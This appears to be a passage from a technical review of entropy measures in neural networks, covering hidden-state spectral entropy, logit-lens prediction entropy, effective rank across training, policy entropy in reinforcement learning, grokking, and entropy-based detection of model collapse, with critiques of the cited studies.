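Dataset entropy, which averages all the tokens of each prompt, lies in between. Suppose that 100 prompts have 100 tokens each, and that the first token's vector is the same in all of them, with a length of 1,000. The first token then adds the same offset, with a length of 10, to every prompt's average. If the remaining tokens add a vector of length 1 to each average, and these vectors are perpendicular to the offset and to one another, the effective number is 1.1. After subtracting the mean, it is 99. A dip in dataset entropy could therefore also come from the first token, even if the averages point in different directions without the offset.

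In *The Generalization Ridge*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) used matrix-based entropies to estimate how much information the last token's hidden state shares with the correct next token. They computed the estimate over many sequences and scaled every vector to length 1 so that long vectors wouldn't dominate. In four models trained further on particular tasks, the estimate generally peaked in the middle or upper-middle layers and then fell.

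The table shows some of their figures for a 12-layer GPT-2 that had learned to continue arithmetic sequences that start again from zero after reaching a fixed limit. The accuracies come from decoding an answer straight after the given layer. The unfamiliar sequences use limits absent from training.

| Layer | Estimated shared information | Accuracy, familiar sequences | Accuracy, unfamiliar sequences |
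|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.02 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.2% | 35.4% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 53.4% | 56.9% |
| 12 | 0.02 | 93.2% | 50.0% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the last layers memorise the training patterns at the expense of general ones. The fall in accuracy on unfamiliar sequences supports this, but the estimate is hard to interpret. The familiar sequences have 13 possible answers. If these are equally common, a hidden state that gives the right one 93% of the time must share at least 2 nats of information with it, about a hundred times the estimate for layer 12. The Gaussian kernel they used probably explains much of the gap. Its bandwidth is 1, and two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so even exact opposites have a similarity of 0.14. The curve therefore does not measure how much information a layer contains about the answer, though it may show where the geometry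 of the hidden states best matches that of the answers. It is also a different quantity from prompt entropy.

### Decoding a prediction at every layer

Spectral entropy describes how hidden states are arranged. Another approach is to turn the hidden state at each layer into a next-token distribution and measure that distribution's entropy. The logit lens produces the distribution by applying the network's final matrix, then softmax, to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if the network had stopped there. Entropy-Lens, a method by Ali and colleagues, computes the Shannon entropy of this distribution at every layer for every token the model generates.

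Ali and colleagues interpret a rise in entropy between two layers as an expansion of the set of candidates for the next token, and a fall as pruning of that set. They define the candidates as the smallest set of tokens that together hold 60% of the probability. In four models, the rank correlation between changes in entropy and changes in the number of candidates ranged from 0.74 to 0.88. This supports their interpretation, but a strong correlation is expected because both quantities measure how flat the same distribution is.

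The resulting curves differ between model families, but small and large models of one family have similar curves when depth is expressed as a fraction of the total. In GPT models, entropy starts high and gradually falls. In Llama models, it starts low, rises to a plateau that lasts for many layers, and drops again at the end. The decoded predictions of Llama models are therefore most spread out in the middle of the network, where prompt entropy is low. These findings are compatible because prediction entropy measures the spread over candidates for a single next token, while prompt entropy measures the spread in the directions of all the vectors in a prompt.

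Ali and colleagues tested how distinctive the curves are with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each curve according to the most similar curves in its training data.

| What the classifier had to identify | Data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Task: continue a story, count its words, or name its main idea or subject | 2,400 prompts, six models | 0.95–0.98 |
| Format: poem, scientific piece or chat log | 450 texts per model, two models | 0.97–0.99 |
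| Whether a multiple-choice answer was right | MMLU, two models | 0.67–0.74 |

The results for format hardly changed across orders ½, 1 and 5. Below an order of about 0.2, the curves of different texts became almost identical, because every token in the vocabulary counts nearly equally at such low orders.

Some of this success may come from differences in the text produced. The model writes numbers when counting words but not when continuing a story, so the entropy of its output should differ between those tasks. In a separate run with Gemma-2-2B, the last layer alone gave an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.68 for the first layer and 0.79 for a middle one. All the layers together gave 0.90, so the inner layers add information. The curves are much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and would make a poor error detector on their own.

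### Whether early layers can be decoded

Training fits the network's final matrix to the last layer's hidden states. Earlier layers may represent the same information along other directions. If they do, the distribution decoded from them is partly an artefact of using the wrong matrix.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues applied the logit lens to Wikipedia text and found that the perplexity of the predictions was above 10,000 in the early layers and 10 to 25 at the end. A perplexity of 10,000 means that the actual next token has an average surprisal of 13.3 bits. If early-layer perplexity is also this high in the Llama models whose early predictions have low entropy, those predictions are confident and almost always wrong, so it would be misleading to describe them as a short list of candidates for the next token.

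The tuned lens addresses the mismatch by training a separate linear correction for each layer. With the logit lens, accuracy on multiple-choice questions in sufficiently large models stayed roughly flat until about halfway through the network and then rose. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the tuned lens on three models. This agreement suggests that the answer has not yet been computed in the early layers, rather than that the logit lens fails to decode it. But the test only measures which of a few options ranks highest, so it doesn't show that the entropy over a whole vocabulary would be the same with both lenses.

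This question affects whether the terms "expansion" and "pruning" are accurate, but not the classification results, since a curve can identify a task even if the early distributions are artefacts. Ali and colleagues tested whether these phases matter by skipping layers while six models answered multiple-choice questions. In both Llama models, skipping only the layer with the largest rise in entropy reduced accuracy to chance. In three of the four Gemma models, skipping the layers with the largest rises did more harm than skipping those with the largest falls, while in the fourth it did less. However, skipping a layer removes everything it does, including any part it has in building the first token's long vector, so a layer can be essential for reasons unrelated to the number of candidates.

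## How entropy changes during training and whether it predicts performance

A language model's training loss, the average surprisal of the next token in its training text, falls almost steadily. Li and colleagues found that the effective rank of the hidden states instead fell, rose and then fell again. They measured it at saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia, two families of open language models, using models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters.

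They computed it from eigenvalues, using the last layer's vector for the last token of each of 15,000 web texts. The long first-token vector that causes the dip in the middle layers therefore does not affect the result.

### Three phases of pretraining

In the first phase, while the learning rate is ramping up, effective rank collapses and the models write repetitive text that ignores the context. In the second phase, effective rank grows two- to threefold. In the third, it shrinks as variance concentrates along the leading directions. The pattern also appears in intermediate layers and with other datasets and text lengths. There may be more than three phases, since effective rank in OLMo-2 7B expands and contracts further late in training.

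To find out what the models learn in each phase, Li and colleagues compared Pythia with a program that predicts the next token by counting. The program finds the longest ending of the current text that occurs in the training data and counts which tokens followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, 89% of these endings were at most five tokens long. The rank correlation between the program's probabilities and Pythia's therefore measures how closely Pythia reproduces short phrases from its training data. The correlation rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then stayed level or fell slightly.

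Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly at about the time the correlation levelled off, so most of the gain came during the contraction. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose in both phases. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short word patterns while effective rank expands and learn to use longer contexts while it contracts.

The timing is only weak evidence for this, because anything a model learns late in training will coincide with the contraction. TriviaQA questions are also short, so the late gain could come from learning more facts rather than from using longer contexts better. Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational".

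In each of six models, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with effective rank across checkpoints (−0.62 to −0.89). Both rise during the expansion, so the negative correlation must come from the rest of training.

### A small model that expands and contracts

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a model simple enough to analyse. It multiplies each input by one matrix to get a vector of d features, multiplies that by a second matrix to get a logit for each class, and applies softmax. Gradient descent trains both matrices on the same loss as a language model. If the two matrices start in balance, each singular value σ_i of the features changes at the rate

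dσ_i/dt = −η g_i σ_i, with g_i = u_iᵀ A v_i

Here η is the learning rate, A is the matrix of prediction errors, and u_i and v_i are the singular vectors that link direction i to the inputs and the classes. The growth rate is proportional to σ_i, so directions that are already large grow faster.

This alone would not lower the effective rank. If singular values of 2 and 1 both grow by 10%, the eigenvalue shares stay at 0.8 and 0.2, and the effective rank stays at 1.65. If the first grows by 20% and the second by 10%, the effective rank falls to 1.59. The contraction therefore also requires g_i to differ between directions, which depends on the errors that remain.

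In the simulation, the common classes separate first. The features then expand as predictions for those classes become more confident. Rare classes separate last. No unused directions remain by that point, so the model encodes the rare classes along existing ones, mostly the dominant one, and the effective rank then falls.

The contraction disappeared when all classes were equally common, and also when the model had three dimensions for four classes. Three dimensions are enough to set four probabilities freely, because adding the same number to every logit leaves softmax unchanged. Replacing the loss with squared error also removed the contraction.

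In this model, contraction requires both skewed class frequencies and a shortage of dimensions. Language models have both, since they represent tens of thousands of tokens of very unequal frequency in only thousands of dimensions. The simulation cannot show whether a transformer would stop contracting without them.

### Removing directions from a trained model

Li and colleagues also altered trained models, which gives better evidence than a correlation over time. They found the directions of highest variance in the hidden states and removed either those directions or all the others. The table gives accuracy on SciQ, where guessing among the four options gives 0.25.

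| Model | Unaltered | Without the top 10 | Top 10 only | Top 50 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

The ten directions with the most variance are neither sufficient nor necessary for this task.

Li and colleagues cite the result as a reason to use effective rank, which gives the rest of the spectrum more weight than the participation ratio or stable rank does. But the result also shows that effective rank can change a lot while accuracy stays the same. In a spectrum of 1,000 directions with a decay exponent of 1, removing the top ten raises the effective rank from about 180 to about 470.

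### Effective rank after pretraining

Developers usually train a base model further in several stages. Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, an open 8-billion-parameter assistant built on Llama 3.1, through three such stages.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | example answers to instructions | rises |
| Direct preference optimisation | pairs of answers, one preferred to the other | rises |
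| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | its own answers, scored by a check such as a known solution | falls |

They suspect that effective rank rises during supervised tuning because the model memorises the examples, at the cost of robustness. To test this, they tuned OLMo-2 1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining on one set of conversations. Later checkpoints, which had higher effective rank, reached a lower loss on that set but did no better, or slightly worse, on another set. These checkpoints also differ in everything else that changes during pretraining, so effective rank may not be the cause of these results.

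For the reinforcement learning stage, they tested how often the model solved competition mathematics problems when allowed several attempts. The score pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They drew N = 512 answers per problem and, where c of these were correct, estimated it as

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from N. After 2,400 steps, the trained model beat its starting point at pass@16 but lost to it at pass@256.

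Such a reversal can happen when training makes good answers more frequent on some problems and very rare on others. Suppose one model solves half of all problems with probability 0.5 per attempt and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem with probability 0.02 per attempt. With 16 attempts, the first solves 50% of the problems and the second 28%. With 256 attempts, the first still solves 50% and the second solves 99%.

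Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search. Effective rank and pass@256 fell in the same run, but the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. Pass@256 can also reward lucky guesses, since a problem with one correct answer out of 512 counts as half solved.

### Output entropy in reinforcement learning

The next-token distribution also becomes more concentrated in this kind of training. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that mean next-token entropy dropped sharply early in training in every run without a countermeasure. Researchers call this quantity policy entropy, because "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model that chooses actions. According to a 2025 summary on Leon Ericsson's blog, the experiments covered eleven models from four families. In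 the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in performance.

Cui and colleagues fitted a curve to the relationship between entropy H and performance R:

R = −a e^H + b

Cui and colleagues fit performance with the equation R = b − a·e^H, where H is the entropy of the model's output in nats and e^H is the effective number of tokens it chooses among. Performance therefore rises linearly as the effective number falls, reaching a ceiling of b − a at zero entropy. They conclude that models improve by giving up entropy and stop improving when none is left. But entropy falls and performance rises throughout a run, so the equation could also fit closely if training affected each separately.

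Their account of why entropy falls rests on a short calculation. If a training step changes the logit of each token i by a small amount δ_i, the probability p_i changes by p_i(δ_i − δ̄), where δ̄ is the average change. Putting this into the definition of Shannon entropy gives

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, δ)

The covariance is over tokens drawn from the distribution. Raising a single token's logit therefore lowers the entropy if the token's surprisal is below the current entropy, and raises it otherwise. For example, the distribution over the tokens "all", "the", "your" and "that" has an entropy of 1.21 nats. Adding 0.1 to the logit of "all" lowers the entropy by about 0.018 nats, while adding the same amount to the logit of "that" raises it by about 0.011 nats.

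Reinforcement learning raises the logits of tokens in answers that scored better than average and lowers the logits of tokens in answers that scored worse. When the model's likely choices also tend to earn rewards, the covariance between probability and reward is positive and entropy falls. Cui and colleagues measured this covariance and found it positive for most of training.

*ENVS* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning cannot raise the entropy of an agent's actions without an explicit bonus for doing so. Its calculation does not support this, because rewarding an unlikely token raises entropy. Its measurements do show the usual decrease. In 54 situations on a computer screen, an agent trained by reinforcement learning had lower action entropy than its base model, while one trained with a supervised loss had higher entropy. Each estimate used eight samples, so plug-in entropy could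 not exceed 3 bits.

### Does keeping entropy high improve the model?

Interventions can test whether the loss of entropy limits performance. Many training methods clip updates, so they stop changing a token's probability once it has risen or fallen by, say, 20%. A token with a probability of 1% can then reach only 1.2% before the next round of sampling, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. Clip-Higher raises the upper limit so that unlikely tokens can gain more probability. Cui and colleagues instead restrict the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov clips these tokens' updates, and KL-Cov penalises changes in their probabilities. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), which studies training on only a few examples, applies the KL-Cov penalty to 0.02% of tokens.

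verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for a training library, compares the remedies with GRPO, a standard method that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. The averages below are plain means of the page's results on seven mathematics benchmarks, and differ from its own averages by up to 1.3 points.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Qwen2.5-32B, average | Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-32B, MATH-500 |
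|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 | 45.2 | 21.8 | 84.2 |
| Clip-Higher | 39.8 | 46.5 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7 | 50.6 | 32.3 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 41.1 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 84.6 |

When entropy under GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was still more than ten times higher. KL-Cov improves scores more for the bigger model and on AIME, a hard competition, but barely changes the score on the easier MATH-500.

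These are genuine interventions, but they change which tokens the model learns from as well as its entropy. Several later results suggest that the choice of tokens matters at least as much:

- *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) found that Clip-Higher prevented the collapse in Qwen3-8B, but performance still stalled later. Its authors blame the opposite problem, an excess of entropy that drowns out the training signal.
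- *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of many training runs, describes one without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed up while accuracy zigzagged. In other runs, low entropy went with useful sharpening. Clip-Cov slowed some collapses without preventing them.
- *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that Cui and colleagues' estimate of entropy change rests on an unreasonable assumption, and that their cutoff penalises tokens that are useful for exploration.

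The covariance also doesn't fully explain the fall in entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that observed entropy changes contradict a prediction of this type because clipping affects them too. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites earlier work that identified the clipping threshold, the number of updates on already sampled answers and the diversity of the training data as key factors.

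A model with low entropy can be accurate but poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match its accuracy well. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that calibration was worse in models whose entropy had collapsed further, though this finding is also a correlation.

### Two entropies measured in different runs

The results above do not establish that effective rank and output entropy fall together in a single run. Li and colleagues report no output entropy for Tülu's reinforcement learning stage, and the entropy results come from other models.

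Output entropy and the effective rank of the hidden states don't have to change together. Multiplying the network's final matrix by 10 has the same effect as a temperature of 0.1. It would lower the entropy of the four-token distribution from 1.75 to 0.28 bits without changing the hidden states or their effective rank. Hidden states can also spread into directions that the final matrix ignores, which raises effective rank without affecting any prediction.

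Results from instruction tuning also suggest that output entropy and representation entropy can move in opposite directions. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered output entropy in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, whereas effective rank rose during Tülu's supervised and preference stages. The models differ, and the tuning of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 may have included reinforcement learning, so a proper test would measure both entropies at the same checkpoints.

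### Grokking

Some small networks memorise their training data quickly but only much later begin to answer new examples correctly. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tracked spectral entropy during grokking and tried to interfere with it.

In one study, a one-layer transformer learned to add two numbers modulo 97 from 20% of all possible pairs. Every 200 steps, the study computed the Shannon entropy of the covariance spectrum of the hidden states just before the output layer, and divided it by log 128, its maximum for 128 dimensions. The network fitted its training data within about 500 steps but took 14,360 steps, on average over ten runs, to reach 99% accuracy on new pairs. In the meantime, the normalised entropy fell from about 0.78 to 0.61, equivalent to a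 fall from about 44 effective directions to 19. In all ten runs, the entropy dropped markedly before the network generalised, on average 1,020 steps earlier.

The study also proposes a threshold of 0.609, the average entropy at the moment of generalisation. It states that entropy falls below this threshold before every network generalises, but individual runs generalised at values from 0.584 to 0.654, so some were still above it. In a repeat with five new runs, three generalised above 0.609. The value also depends on the task, and was 0.655 for combining permutations of five objects. On that task, the test for a marked drop in entropy detected one before generalisation in only five of the ten runs.

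To look beyond correlation, Truong and colleagues mixed the hidden states of different examples during training, replacing each state with a sum of 90% of itself and 10% of another example's state.

| Condition | Runs that generalised | Average step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| Mixing, with weights rescaled to their normal size | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

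The third condition makes it unlikely that a change in weight size explains the delay. Truong and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the fall in entropy drives generalisation, though they acknowledge that mixing may have side effects, for instance on the gradients.

A more basic difficulty is that mixing does not act on spectral entropy directly. If the two examples are unrelated, the covariance of the mixed vectors is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 times the original, and this rescaling leaves the entropy unchanged. Mixing can therefore affect entropy only through what the network learns from the mixed examples, and training on them could delay generalisation without any change in entropy. All ten networks in the basic mixing condition also generalised eventually, so either mixing did not prevent their entropy from falling or they generalised without the fall.

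A fall in entropy does not guarantee that a network will generalise. In a plain feedforward network trained on addition modulo 41, normalised entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, yet accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The spectrum became concentrated in both this network and the transformer, but only the transformer's leading directions came to match the waves, or Fourier components, from which a network can compute modular addition.

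Truong and colleagues also used entropy to forecast when a network would generalise. The distance from the threshold explained about half of the variance in the remaining time, with a 95% margin of about 6,000 steps either way. They report an average error of 4.1%, but they measured it one step before generalisation, when the number of steps already taken almost equals the number being predicted. The distance predicted the remaining time far better than weight size or training accuracy did. However, they did not compare it with the number of steps elapsed, an obvious alternative predictor because the remaining time shrinks as training goes on. These results all come from one-layer transformers on algebraic tasks, and the study includes no language models.

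### Predicting accuracy without labels

If effective rank predicted performance, developers could choose between models without labelled test data. Garrido and colleagues, who designed RankMe for networks that learn from unlabelled images, argued that classes are easier to separate with a flat boundary when representations use more directions. Supporters of α-ReQ, the decay exponent of the spectrum, argued instead that the ideal value is near 1. They cited a proof that certain linear networks generalise almost optimally only at that exponent.

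Arputharaj and colleagues tested both claims on 260 vision models in August 2026. They took each model's final features for six image datasets, fitted a linear classifier, and computed rank correlations between its accuracy and each metric. The table gives the range of correlations over the six datasets, with the number that were statistically significant in brackets. RankMe here uses singular values. Intrinsic dimension is a local measure, based on the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours.

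| Metric | All 260 models | 32 self-supervised models | 209 supervised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.09 to 0.46 (5) | −0.18 to 0.62 (2) | 0.18 to 0.52 (5) |
| RankMe divided by number of dimensions | −0.55 to 0.01 (1) | 0.00 to 0.61 (3) | −0.59 to −0.15 (2) |
| Stable rank | −0.26 to 0.41 (5) | 0.37 to 0.89 (6) | −0.28 to 0.36 (3) |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.76 to −0.18 (6) | −0.88 to 0.28 (5) | −0.66 to −0.11 (3) |

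A rank correlation between 0.09 and 0.46 doesn't help much in choosing a model. If the values have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, RankMe would pick the more accurate of two random models between 53% and 66% of the time. It also does poorly on self-supervised models, which it was designed for. However, Garrido and colleagues computed RankMe on the output of an extra module that developers normally discard after training, so the result is not an exact test of their proposal.

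RankMe appears to predict performance much better within a single type of architecture. Across four types and six datasets, 23 of the 24 correlations are significant and positive, ranging from 0.36 to 0.94. But wider models can reach a higher effective rank, and they may be more accurate for other reasons. When RankMe is divided by the number of dimensions, only one of the 24 correlations is significantly positive, and eight are significantly negative. Much of RankMe's apparent success within an architecture may therefore come from model width, which a developer can look up without computing RankMe.

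The exponent predicts performance less well. Among models with exponents below 1, accuracy should rise as the exponent approaches 1, but on three datasets it fell, with correlations from −0.32 to −0.54.

Arputharaj and colleagues propose that RankMe reliably detects collapse but does not otherwise measure the quality of representations. The first part makes sense because features that lie along a single line give a linear classifier only one number to work with, which is too little to tell 100 classes apart. When features use many directions, effective rank counts those that carry noise as well as those that help. The correlations fit this explanation, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis and do not test it separately.

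Low intrinsic dimension was the most consistent sign of an accurate model, but this is only a correlation, and it was weak for satellite images and photographs of scenes. The finding is compatible with the idea that effective rank should be high, because a representation can have both properties. For example, points along a curve that winds through 100 directions have an intrinsic dimension of 1, but their effective rank can be close to 100.

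None of these figures applies directly to language models. The vision models with higher effective rank were slightly more accurate, but within each language model that Li and colleagues studied, checkpoints with higher effective rank were less accurate on SciQ. The first result compares finished networks and the second compares stages of one network's training, so the same rise in effective rank could be a good sign when choosing between models and a bad sign when choosing a checkpoint.

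## Detecting the loss of rare outputs

A language model trained on text written by other models can stop producing rare words and ideas. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called this "model collapse". They described an early stage, in which a model loses the tails of the original distribution, and a late stage, in which its outputs vary little and no longer resemble the original data.

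A simple model shows why rare words disappear first. It stores the frequency of every word in its training text and writes a new text of the same length by drawing words independently at those frequencies. The next generation learns from the new text. A word missing from one generation's text then has a frequency of zero, so it can never return. A word with an expected count of 1 has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation and an 83% chance of disappearing within nine. The chance of disappearing within nine generations is 15% for a word with an expected count of 10, and below one in 100 million for a word with an expected count of 100.

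Order-2 entropy changes little when rare outputs are lost. If each generation's text has N words, the expected collision probability C rises by (1 − C)/N per generation. Text from GPT-2 has a collision probability of about 0.008. With N = 13,000, nine generations would raise it to about 0.0087, which lowers the order-2 entropy by only 0.12 bits. Over those nine generations, most of the words that had appeared about once would disappear.

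In a real language model, order-2 entropy can even rise while words disappear.

### Nine generations of GPT-2

Srivastava started from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In each generation, the model continued 256 short extracts from books, writing up to 176 tokens for each, and then trained on the result. The main experiment generated the training text at eleven temperatures, with five random seeds for each and no truncation.

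After nine generations, every model wrote a longer text for measurement. All used the same sampler settings (temperature 1, top-p 0.95), so differences between the texts come from the models, not the settings. The entropies describe the word frequencies in these texts. Order 0 corresponds to richness, the number of different words.

The table shows how five of the eleven groups changed between the original model and the ninth generation. Entropies are in bits, and the texts are of equal length. The last column gives the factor by which perplexity rose on *Persuasion*, a novel that Srivastava kept out of the training text.

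| Training temperature | Different words | Shannon | Order 2 | Min-entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −95% | −3.39 | −1.50 | −0.59 | × 11.6 |
| 0.90 | −87% | −2.26 | −0.89 | −0.23 | × 7.8 |
| 1.00 | −43% | +0.08 | +0.94 | +0.93 | × 3.8 |
| 1.10 | +85% | +3.14 | +4.87 | +4.16 | × 8.1 |
| 1.50 | +248% | +4.87 | +7.25 | +7.37 | × 109.8 |

Every measure falls at low temperatures and rises at high ones, but each changes from loss to gain at a different temperature: 0.927 for min-entropy, 0.962 for order 2, 0.997 for Shannon entropy and 1.035 for richness. These values are linearly interpolated between the tested temperatures, so the third decimal means little. Adding more temperatures moved the order-2 value from 0.949 to 0.962.

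At temperatures between 0.927 and 1.035, the models use fewer different words, yet their most common word becomes less dominant. This range includes ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1.

### Fewer words, higher entropy

In the first 13,000 words of each text, the ninth generation at temperature 1 used 24% fewer distinct words than the original model, but its order-2 entropy was 0.91 bits higher, an 88% increase in the effective number of words.

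Both changes can occur together because they happen in different parts of the distribution. In the full-length texts, "the" fell from 4.9% of all words to 1.8%, which reduced its contribution to the collision probability from 0.0024 to 0.0003. That reduction is more than half of the total drop from 0.0078 to 0.0041. The ten most common words account for 104% of the drop, and the remaining words offset it slightly. A thousand words that each appear once in a text of 13,000 words contribute only 0.000006 to the collision probability.

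When Srivastava deleted the 50 most common words from both texts, all four entropies fell, by 0.39 to 0.97 bits. The gain in entropy therefore came entirely from function words such as "the", "of" and "to" becoming less dominant, while the rest of the vocabulary became more concentrated. Using fewer function words is not obviously an improvement, since it could mean the grammar has deteriorated.

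The loss of words also does not show in short texts. In the first 250 words, the ninth generation used 21% more different words than the original model, because it repeated "the" less often. The two models used about the same number of different words in the first 3,000, and the ninth generation used 39% fewer in the first 40,000. An experimenter who compared samples of 1,000 words would wrongly conclude that the vocabulary had grown.

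Even a sample of 13,000 words is too small to measure richness. Srivastava treated the word frequencies of one original text as the true distribution and drew 13,000 words from it. The draws contained only 31% of the possible words, although the estimate of order-2 entropy was accurate to about 0.01 bits.

The probability of unseen words is more informative here. A variant of the Good–Turing estimate gave 9.3% for the original model's full-length text and 4.6% for the ninth generation's, so the tail had lost about half its probability. Comparing texts of equal length therefore understates the loss of words, because it samples the original model's longer tail less completely. To correct for this, Srivastava compared about 69,000 words from the original model with about 15,000 from the ninth generation, lengths at which the estimated unseen probability is the same. The ninth generation then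 had 73% fewer different words, instead of 43%. These estimates assume that word order does not matter, which is only roughly true of text.

### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

Srivastava fixed the analysis in advance and repeated the experiment with five new seeds. He also ran it on other models, training some of them with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table gives the temperature at which each measure changes from a loss to a gain.

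| Model | Min-entropy | Order 2 | Shannon | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.927 | 0.962 | 0.997 | 1.035 |
| GPT-2, new seeds | 0.906 | 0.962 | 0.999 | 1.032 |
| GPT-2, LoRA | 0.884 | 0.932 | 0.950 | 0.961 |
| OLMo-2 1B, LoRA | 0.940 | 1.000 | 1.011 | 1.020 |
| German GPT-2 | 0.984 | 1.004 | 1.030 | 1.055 |
| Hindi GPT-2 | 1.000 | 1.020 | 1.035 | 1.044 |

The order is the same in every row, but the temperatures differ. At a temperature of 1, GPT-2 loses words when all its weights are trained and gains them with LoRA. The Hindi result is weak because richness did not fall while min-entropy rose at any tested temperature, and because a small change in how the program handles punctuation reverses the order of the first two crossings.

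The results also depend on the unit counted. Srivastava counted the English and Hindi texts again in other units, such as characters, bytes and another model's tokens. Min-entropy still turned before richness in 12 of 13 distinct measurements, but the full order of all four measures held in only nine. For sequences of three words, the order reversed. At a temperature of 1, single words became more evenly spread, but the min-entropy of three-word sequences fell by 0.83 bits because the models had begun to write loops such as "haydn haydn haydn".

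Entropy measured over the wrong unit can hide the near-total loss of a script. After training at a temperature of 1.5, a Chinese model had almost stopped writing Chinese, and its samples contained an average of 145 Chinese characters each among fragments of Latin script. The entropy of those characters was still an ordinary-looking 4.5 bits. Only the share of Chinese characters in the output revealed the loss, having fallen from 84% to 0.05%.

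No theory predicts the separate crossings. If a model stored word frequencies exactly and wrote infinitely long texts, each generation would raise every frequency to the power 1/T and rescale. Measures of every positive order would then switch from falling to rising at exactly T = 1, and richness would never change. A simulation with finite texts and some smoothing reproduced part of the pattern, with min-entropy switching at 0.993 and richness at 1.129, but these temperatures don't match GPT-2's.

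### Entropy can rise or fall as a model gets worse

All the models in the first table got worse at predicting human text, whether their entropies rose or fell. Srivastava concludes that the direction of change at any single order is not a reliable sign of damage.

Healthy models can show the same changes as collapsing ones. After training on human books, GPT-2 used 36% fewer different words and its min-entropy rose by 0.43 bits. But it had adapted to a particular kind of writing, and its perplexity on *Persuasion* fell to 0.6 times the original value.

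He then tested two alarms on five collapsing runs, five runs trained on human text and five unchanged models. The first went off if richness or min-entropy changed by more than one bit. It detected three of the collapsing runs and gave no false alarms. The second used the same rule but also went off if the two measures moved in opposite directions by more than 0.2 bits each. It detected all five collapsing runs but also flagged all five runs trained on human text.

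Other cases mislead in different ways:

- Training text generated with top-p of 0.6 lowers order-2 entropy by 1.49 bits at a temperature of 1 and by 1.26 bits at 1.18. This looks like a partial recovery, but perplexity rises 37-fold instead of 12-fold.
- A small Qwen assistant lost 59% of its words when training on truncated text, while its order-2 entropy rose by 0.47 bits. The cause was a default setting that makes the program avoid tokens it has already used. With this setting off, the assistant lost 86% of its words and its order-2 entropy fell by 1.18 bits.

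Comparing entropy between models is more reliable than checking whether one model's entropy rises or falls. In ten settings with different languages, models and training methods, training on text truncated at top-p 0.8 always led to lower entropy than training on untruncated text, at all nine orders tested. But the two kinds of training moved entropy in opposite directions, consistently across seeds, in only three of the ten settings at order 2 and seven at order infinity.

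The absolute change in richness also identified degraded models well, with an AUROC of 0.970. But the number of training generations alone, which uses no information from the text, scored 0.908. Much of the measure's success may therefore come from detecting that a model has been through many rounds of training.

### Diversity lost from finite training sets

A model trained only on real data can also miss part of that data's range, because its training set is a sample. On average, a sample has less entropy than its source. In *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) extend this result to the Vendi score and ask whether image generators inherit this lower diversity.

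The expected spectral entropy never falls as a sample grows. The proof takes a sample of n + 1 items and forms every smaller sample that leaves out one item. The covariance matrices of these smaller samples average to the full sample's matrix, so their average entropy cannot exceed the full sample's entropy. For example, the sample A, A, B has an entropy of 0.92 bits. Leaving out one item gives A, B in two cases and A, A in the third, with an average entropy of 0.67 bits.

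Farnia and colleagues then compared images from 21 trained generators with real images, using a Gaussian kernel and equal sample sizes. Every generator scored below the real data. The table gives the range for each dataset.

| Images | Vendi score (order 1), real | Generated | RKE (order 2), real | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 2,534 | 1,655–2,280 | 36.8 | 26.9–34.1 |
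| FFHQ faces | 513 | 153–344 | 14.5 | 7.2–10.8 |
| LSUN bedrooms | 275 | 197–239 | 11.6 | 8.1–10.2 |

At order 1, the best generator falls short by 10% on ImageNet, 13% on bedrooms and 33% on faces. The ranking again depends on the order. On ImageNet, the generator ADM has the highest Vendi score, but LDM has the highest RKE score.

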